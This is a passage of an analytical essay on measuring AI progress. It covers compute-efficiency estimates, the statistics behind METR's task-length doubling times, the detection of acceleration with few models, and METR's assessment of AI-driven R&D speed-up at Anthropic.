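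An error that all models share can leave the estimated rate of improvement unchanged. For example, doubling every compute figure would make every recipe look worse by the same amount. But an error that grows over time changes the rate. Suppose researchers overestimated the compute of the newest models by a factor of three but had the right figures for models from two years earlier. They would overstate the yearly growth in compute by a factor of about 1.7 and understate the yearly efficiency gain by the same factor, so an estimate of 6× a year should have been about 10×.

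Something similar may have happened with Claude. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point that day and added that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic also believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, an advantage that overestimates of its compute would hide.

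Anthropic had corrected an outside figure before, when it told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It helps to know that most of the 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but researchers cannot tell from an upper limit how large the error was for each model or whether it grew over time.

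Missing compute can push the estimated rate the other way. Most compute figures cover only pretraining, although developers now use reinforcement learning heavily afterwards. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as IT之家 reported from Kaplan's data. If researchers leave out the compute behind such improvements, the models seem to have improved without using more of it. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in the analysis, but names Grok 4 as one that used a lot. The bias will grow if more developers use that much compute in post-training.

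### Comparing and combining the estimates

In a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho compared estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. The error bars in Ho's chart run from about 1.1× to 300× a year, though the table of underlying estimates lists ranges from 1.5× to 400×. Ho concluded that the compute needed falls "several times per year" and declined to defend a more precise number.

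Ho draws that conclusion because different methods, Amodei's remarks and comparisons between individual models all point to rapid progress. Any single estimate is uncertain because the data are few, the statistical assumptions are doubtful and none of the estimates fully captures improvements in post-training. Developers may also train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to other work, which would exaggerate progress. Ho expects this effect to be small because models generalise to some extent.

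The results from 2024 to 2026 differ in what they measure as well as in their size:

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%, though Epoch AI's table labels it 95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability frontier, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%, judgement) |
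| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation from small models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× if the exponent gap changes by 25% |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Experiments with small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The studies of published models are not independent. Scher and both teams led by Ho relied on compute estimates that Epoch AI had collected, and the two 2025 analyses cover many of the same models. A wrong figure for a prominent model could therefore affect several results. The two experimental studies avoid this problem, and both give lower rates, which weakens the case for applying "several times per year" to pretraining alone at every scale. They don't refute that rate for the abilities of finished models, because they leave out post-training and use far smaller models.

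Shared errors limit how much researchers can learn by averaging. If n studies are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of r, the error of their average on a logarithmic scale is

√((1 + (n − 1)r)/n)

times the error of one study. Suppose four studies each have an interval that extends a factor of 10 either way. If their errors are independent, the interval for the average extends a factor of 3.2 either way. If the correlation is 0.5, it extends a factor of 6.2, and even an unlimited number of similar studies could not reduce this below 5.1.

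Analysts often give more weight to studies with narrower intervals, which works badly when the intervals include different kinds of error. If the 2025 family-based estimate's range of 1× to 50× were treated as a 95% interval, Patel and Han's result would receive about 400 times its weight because their interval leaves out so much error. The weighted average would be 1.6× a year, almost exactly Patel and Han's figure.

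Averaging can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one study estimates 3× a year and another 27×, and each has a 95% interval that extends a factor of three either way. If the studies are independent, the usual average is 9×, with an interval of 4.1× to 20×, which excludes both original estimates. An analyst who thinks either study might be right, but doesn't know which, can instead give each a 50% probability and combine their distributions. The resulting 95% interval is 1.2× to 68×. Combining the studies only makes sense if both measure the same quantity. A rate for catching up and a rate for pretraining at a fixed scale can both be right, so it is better to report them separately.

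Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. It covers all training compute, including post-training, for which there is even less evidence. One estimate is that early reasoning models brought a one-time gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The only yearly figure Ho found for post-training was Anthropic's informal estimate of 3×, which the company published without explanation.

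## Doubling times of task length, March 2025 to November 2026

METR estimates the doubling time of task length using only models' results on a set of tasks, the time people take to do the same tasks, and the models' release dates. It doesn't use estimates of training compute, so errors in compute figures and compute slopes don't affect its results. METR's published doubling time fell from about 7 months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. The trend is better established than the time horizon of any single recent model, because each model's horizon depends on its own fitted slope.

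### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person 3 seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, given only examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

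The task lengths come from more than 800 timed attempts by professionals, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR had no usable time, a researcher estimated one.

Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

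probability of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The capability score uses the same S-shaped curve σ, with ln h replacing capability and ln t replacing difficulty. Unlike in the capability score, human completion times fix the difficulty in advance.

The same two numbers give the length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time:

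80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that slope, predicted success falls slowly with task length, from 98% on one-minute tasks to 91% on 15-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. Two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, as METR (2026) pointed out in January.

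The last step fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, using only models that set a record. The slope gives the number of doublings a year. The curve-fitting step doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons did grow exponentially from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months.

### What the bootstrap leaves fixed

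METR calculates its intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curves to each resulting sample. Drawing whole families first accounts for the similarity between tasks within a family, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one.

But every redraw contains the same models, so the interval for the doubling time shows only how much the estimate might have changed if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for the possibility that developers might have released somewhat different models, or that METR might have tested others. METR skips some releases because testing takes time and staff. The trend published in January 2026 used only 11 record-setting models, several of them from the same companies.

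A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose 11 models are spread evenly over 2.7 years, and a typical model truly lies half a doubling (a factor of 1.4) above or below the trend. By the usual formula for a fitted line, this scatter alone would give a 95% interval of about 114 to 153 days around a doubling time of 131 days. METR's own interval for that estimate is 107 to 161 days. Combining the two sources of error gives about 105 to 175 days, so including the scatter would mainly raise the upper end of METR's interval.

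The interval also leaves out any error in the human times or the shape of the curve. It doesn't cover other kinds of work, because resampling METR's software tasks gives no information about how models do on tasks outside the suite.

### From seven months to 3.6

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite with 228 tasks instead of 170. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR published these doubling times for the two versions:

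| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimates in the first row agree partly because METR reused the old horizons of models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the second row, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower horizons at the start of the period and higher ones at the end made the trend line steeper.

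The new estimate of 131 days lies within the old interval, as METR notes, but the old estimate of 165 days lies outside the new one. The two suites also share most of their tasks, so their results should agree more closely than results from two independent sets of tasks would. METR attributes the difference to the new tasks having a slightly different distribution of difficulty and a slightly different trend.

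The starting date affected the estimates more than the choice of task suite did. On Time Horizon 1.1, task length grew 3.6× a year on the trend since 2019, 6.9× on the trend since 2023, and 17× on the trend since 2024. The bootstrap cannot capture this effect because the analyst chooses the starting date before resampling starts.

Horizon estimates for individual models became very uncertain in 2026. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 12 hours. In May it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That estimate was at the upper limit of what the suite could measure, and METR cautioned that results there were noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter from the same month. METR added no models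 to the chart after that.

The next update, on 20 November 2026, used an enlarged task suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days), or growth in task length of about 10× a year. This estimate falls within the January interval for models since 2023, so it is weak evidence that growth has sped up, especially as the tasks changed along with the models.

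The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast doubling time applies to work that a program can check, and nobody has shown that judgement improves at the same rate.

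### Why intervals widen near the longest tasks

Uncertainty grew sharply once models approached the top of the suite:

| Model | Horizon | Interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
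| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

Dozens of tasks are shorter than the length at which o3 succeeds half the time and dozens are longer, but few tasks are longer than the length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and none takes more than about 30 hours.

Some redraws leave out, by chance, most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. The fitted curve then crosses 50% far beyond the longest task, where there are no data to constrain it. Many shorter tasks constrain the lower limit, so the interval is lopsided. The lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.4, and the upper limit is the estimate multiplied by 5.5.

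When METR raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the other 26.

It may seem odd that Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model, has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6. The slope β offers a possible explanation. A small error in a model's odds of success shifts the horizon by an amount that depends on β:

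error in ln h ≈ error in log-odds ÷ β

If lucky results raise a success rate that should be 50% to 62%, an error of 0.5 in the log-odds, the estimated horizon is 2.3 times too long with a β of 0.6 but only 1.6 times too long with a β of 1. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. Together with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that implies a β of 1. The model's interval can therefore be narrower without better data on long tasks, but it also relies more heavily on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond 30 hours.

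### One slope for each model

The dependence on β has the same form as the problem with the compute slope k. The curve can also be written as

log-odds of success = a − β · ln t

where a is the log-odds on a one-minute task if t is in minutes. The horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, so

ln h = a/β

The horizon is therefore exp(a/β), which has the same form as the yearly compute-efficiency gain, exp(Δb/k). If a stays at its value for Opus 4.6, raising β from 0.60 to 0.65 cuts the horizon from 12 hours to about 7. In practice the horizon changes less, because the results on medium-length tasks constrain the middle of the curve, so the fit adjusts a and β together.

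In March 2026 METR published a note on how much the remaining sensitivity matters. In the most telling test, METR took the data for Opus 4.6, turned every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and refitted the curve. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The cause is the way the fit penalises unexpected results. Under maximum likelihood, the standard method METR uses, failing a task on which the curve predicts 99.9% success is penalised ten times as heavily as failing one on which it predicts 50%. Models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the large penalty for these failures leads to a flatter curve, which predicts a lower chance of success on easy tasks. A flatter curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and there are few long tasks in the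 data to keep it down, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve could be steeper. The two pairs of horizons imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95 and that the curves cross between five and six hours. The steeper curve predicts more success than the original on tasks shorter than that, and less on longer ones. METR found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, the model nearest the end of the suite.

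A mistake in the fitting procedure had pushed in the same direction. Until early March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes, a form of regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. The flattening tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

METR also tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve. One capped success at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task was less surprising. Others used S-shaped curves with thicker tails, or followed the data without assuming a particular shape. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than the published one, by up to 35%, though these estimates all lie well inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours.

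METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The version in which all models share a single slope, β, predicted best, apparently because giving each model its own slope adds more noise than information. Its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is a little over 8 hours.

An analyst with three Llama families must also choose between separate slopes and a common one, but has too few families to test which predicts better. METR had 20 models and about 80 task families, enough to answer the question by experiment. When the note was written, METR's published estimates still used separate slopes.

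The choice of tasks affects the estimate at least as much as the choice of curve. Excluding the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five tasks in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these five. Opus 4.6 may simply be good at this kind of work. METR considers task selection the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, and the bootstrap includes it.

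### A curved conversion from time to difficulty

The methods in the March note that dropped the S-shaped curve fitted a separate shape to each model. In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian used the combined data from all 26 models to estimate one shared shape. They kept the common β and replaced ln t in the formula with a spline (a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces) that could only rise as tasks got longer. The spline converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI.

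The second version also gives each task its own difficulty, which may lie above or below the spline, and lets tasks in the same family deviate together. It accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. If attempts were independent, as METR's usual fit assumes, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual share is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

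Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions predicted better than METR's common-slope curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which fall in the flat stretch of the spline from 2 to 30 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon lies outside METR's 95% interval.

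The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes the estimates that attract the most attention. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, but the reanalysis does affect what a doubling means. The horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Nearly three of those doublings took place below 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult than shorter ones.

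One result suggests that METR's chart may measure ability better than it measures time. Nguyen and Fithian's second version also gives each model an ability score that does not pass through the spline. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the reanalysis's own horizons do. A steady trend on METR's chart would then reflect steadily rising ability on the suite, even where the conversion into hours is inaccurate.

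Nobody knows whether the straight part of the spline continues past 30 hours. If it flattened again, horizons would grow quickly with little gain in ability. If it became steep, they would stall. METR's usual curve would not show either change. This uncertainty matters more for the enlarged suite of November 2026, whose longest tasks go well past the range that Nguyen and Fithian could study.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

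When ErnestScribbler let the human times vary in November 2026, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

That factor of 2.3 is the typical spread between people. If METR's testers were all that much slower than the workers a reader has in mind, every task length and horizon would be 2.3 times too long. METR's own estimate of the spread between single attempts is similar, at about 2.2.

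The trend survives because it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If every recorded time is too long by a factor m, then

log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂ m

The last term is the same for every model, so it shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope or the doubling time. An error of 2.3× equals 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, models would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later than the chart indicates.

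People's failed attempts cause a similar error. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up and would have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest models' horizons rose by one of those figures and the newest models' by the other, the difference would be only a fifth of a doubling.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes a larger claim about level, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and Moss argues that the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. But Moss says this shift in level would change timelines by no more than about a year. The size of the error is in dispute. METR's alternative curves mostly gave longer 80% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also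 let difficulty vary between tasks of equal length, and their curves for the strongest models were close to METR's.

An error does affect the doubling time if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Newer models have longer horizons, so an error confined to long tasks changes only the end of the trend. Suppose strong testers took on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for, so that a task ten times as long appeared only 7.9 times as long. The recorded horizons would then show only 90% of the true number of doublings, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would mean a true one of 118 days.

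Random errors can have the opposite effect. METR estimates in its note that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high by chance, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. This inflates the horizons of models near the top of the suite.

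METR estimated the effect by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. As a simpler check, it capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

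A 36% reduction for the newest model alone removes about 0.65 of a doubling. Measured from end to end, the trend from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would then have 6.8 doublings instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would be about 10% longer. A line fitted to all the models would change less, because most of their estimates would stay the same. The regularization mistake had a similar but smaller effect, since a 20% cut at the top lengthens the end-to-end doubling time by about 4%.

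When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with estimated completion times, they found a doubling time even shorter than seven months. They suspected that the time estimates, which assume a programmer who knows the software well, were especially low for the easier problems. Such underestimates would make early models look less capable than they were and exaggerate the growth since.

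How long a task takes depends heavily on how well the person doing it knows the software. On problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio were the same for short and long tasks, it would change the estimated task lengths but not their doubling time. It is not known whether the ratio is the same.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents evidence that extrapolations from METR's results get both the level and the slope of task length wrong for real work. In data from inside two AI companies, models completed tasks of about 9 minutes 80% of the time at Google and tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The extrapolated lengths were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations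 implied.

The contractors' times would account for part of the gap in level, since a factor of 5 to 18 would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly 2- to 7-fold. The slower growth casts more doubt on the doubling time, but it covers only a few months. As models improve, people may also give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. METR had not measured these models, so the comparison is with an extrapolation from other scores.

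An error in the newest horizons distorts the estimated doubling time more when the trend covers fewer doublings. If those horizons are too long by a factor of two, a trend that appears to cover eight doublings really covers seven, and the true doubling time is a seventh longer than the estimate. A single year at the November 2026 rate covers only 3.3 doublings, so the same error would make a true doubling time of 5.2 months appear to be 3.6 months.

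## Testing for an acceleration with few models, 2025 and 2026

A single yearly rate describes AI progress well only if the trend is straight. To test whether progress has sped up, researchers split the record at a date, fit one line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the acceleration ratio. A ratio of 1× means no change, and 2× means that models improved twice as fast after the split as before it. Most ratios published in 2025 and 2026 lie between 1.4× and 2×, but one analysis gave ratios from 1.86× to 4.3× depending on the split date.

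### Eight models before the break and four after

The ratio is harder to estimate than either slope. It inherits the errors of both, and the later slope usually rests on a handful of models from a short period. By the usual formula for a fitted line,

standard error of a slope = s ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

where s is the typical scatter of single models around the line. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and a typical model scores 2 points above or below the trend. The first eight models improve at 14 points a year and the next four at 28:

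| | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 4 |
| Time from first to last | 21 months | 9 months |
| Slope, in points a year | 14 | 28 |
| Standard error | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The later slope is fitted to half as many models as the earlier one, and those models cover less than half as much time, so its standard error is three times as large. The 95% confidence interval is ±17% for the earlier slope and ±25% for the later one. The later slope is twice the earlier one, and Fieller's method gives this ratio a 95% interval of 1.4× to 2.7×, with the upper limit 34% above the estimate. If the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same 12 models, the interval widens to between 1.35× and 2.8×.

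Waiting reduces the standard error of the later slope more than testing extra models does. Four models spread over 18 months, rather than nine months, would halve the error, while eight models within the original nine months would reduce it by only a fifth.

With 12 models like these, an analyst would usually notice a doubling but often miss anything smaller. The next table gives the chance that the later slope comes out significantly steeper than the earlier one at the 95% level:

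| True ratio | Scatter of 2 points | Scatter of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 20% | 8% |
| 1.5× | 46% | 15% |
| 2× | 96% | 46% |

### Choosing the break after seeing the data

These calculations assume that the analyst fixed the date of the break in advance. In practice, people often look for an acceleration because a recent model did surprisingly well, and they put the break shortly before it. Suppose that 11 of the 12 models lie exactly on a single line of 14 points a year, and the newest is 4 points above it by luck. The ratio then depends on how many models the analyst places after the break:

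| Models after the break | Later slope, in points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2 | 1.2× |
| 4 | 18.8 | 1.3× |
| 3 | 22 | 1.6× |
| 2 | 30 | 2.1× |

Progress is steady in every row, and a later break only gives the lucky model more influence over the slope. Having a computer search for the best break doesn't solve the problem, because it picks the date at which luck looks most like a real change. A fair test has to run the same search on data without an acceleration and count how often it finds one anyway.

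Ho and colleagues did this in the 2025 study that introduced the capability score. They simulated models whose ability rose steadily and then accelerated, generated benchmark results for them, and fitted capability scores to those results. They then located the break by computer and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio passed a threshold. With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the test detected a doubling within 2 to 3 months.

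Larger accelerations of 4× or 8× hardly shortened the time to detection. Noise mattered far more. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The test's speed came with many false alarms. In simulations with steady progress, it signaled an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 25% chance to 47%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further study, alongside other evidence.

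On the real data, the estimated break was in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of 1.95×. This is just below the 2× the team required, but that means little because steady progress so often produced ratios above the threshold. Ho and colleagues point out that METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, with the doubling time falling from 7 months to 4, a ratio of 1.75×. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though the two analyses share many models.

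A ratio above 1× also doesn't establish that the trend changed slope suddenly. Epoch AI later compared several curves on four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. Two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast. But several other curves that steepen over time fitted almost as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A one-time jump, a gradual curve and a sudden change of slope can all give the same ratio but imply different rates of progress for the following year.

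### Anthropic's index in 2026

Anthropic began to publish acceleration ratios for its own models in April 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic used its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The trend included only Claude models that had set a company record. Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and two of the breaks gave these slopes:

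| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3× |

The earlier slopes are almost identical, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the later ones. Mythos Preview is the only model after Opus 4.6 to set a record, so the 4.3× figure reflects a single jump over about two months. The example with one lucky model showed the same pattern, although Mythos Preview's high score may not have been luck.

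Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, partly because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure its ability precisely. Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Like METR's bootstrap, this method kept the set of models fixed. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable set could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

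Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 gives a slope of 13.6 points a year, fitted to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, well within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 134 points on the public index, with an interval of 130 to 139, so an error of a few points in one model's score is quite possible.

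Opus 4.7's return to the old trend suggests that Mythos Preview may have been a one-off. But Opus 4.7 had no effect on the acceleration ratio, because the calculation includes only models that set a record, and it scored below Mythos Preview. Any ordinary model released after an exceptional one would be excluded for the same reason.

The earlier slope, up to Opus 4.6, also changed, from 15.7 points a year in the first system card to 13.6 in the second. That change would raise the ratio by 15% even if the newest models' scores stayed the same.

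In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. It estimated the model's score from 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, reports that all the values on the chart shifted slightly. The newsletter thezvi reports that the ratio was about 1.7× by the time of the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card.

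None of these ratios shows what caused the faster progress. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and, in the Mythos Preview card, credited the gains it could identify to human researchers. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times that improvement, because research also requires computing power to test ideas at scale. It also noted that Mythos Preview could speed up only the work that came after it, so a rising trend up to that model reflects help from earlier models.

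### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8×.

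METR also published an overall judgement based on the index, the interviews and other internal data. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3× or 3×.

The confidence interval for the index excludes 1× (no acceleration), but it does not account for every choice the analysts made. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× under alternative choices. An estimate of 1.1× would be hard to distinguish from steady progress. METR's overall range of 1.3× to 3× is wider than the confidence interval, as expected if it allows for more kinds of error.

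#### Unreleased models

METR had scores for models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October 2026, along with one unreleased model from 2022. thezvi notes that with public models alone, a reader could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up on an otherwise unchanged trend. The three newer models make that argument harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

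The increase of 0.2 is small compared with the interval. The continued fast progress after Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, because models at the far end of a short trend are the most informative about its slope.

Unreleased models also need consistent dates. Suppose a company usually releases a model three months after training ends, and an analyst dates the older models by release but the newest by the end of training. A year of steady progress could then appear to take nine months, giving a ratio of 1.33× without any acceleration.

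#### How much of it is due to AI

Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%. This figure is a guess with no confidence interval, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025.

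If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI would have multiplied progress by about 1.7. As a rough comparison, The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier.

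Anthropic estimated in April that a 40-fold productivity gain would double the pace of progress. If each doubling of productivity raises the pace by the same percentage, a 12-fold gain would multiply it by about 1.6. That is close to 1.7, but both figures depend on guesses, and people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

#### Redactions

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, details of possible bottlenecks, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders have struggled to make from public data. Readers can therefore examine the published index trend but not the main evidence behind the broader judgement of 2×.

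Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

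#### Reasons the ratio could be wrong

The index mainly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may not have sped up as much. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's models increasingly reach the top of the available benchmarks.

METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. That would inflate the ratio even if the later slope is correct. If the normal pace were 25% faster than the one METR measured for those years, the ratio would fall from 1.9× to 1.5×.

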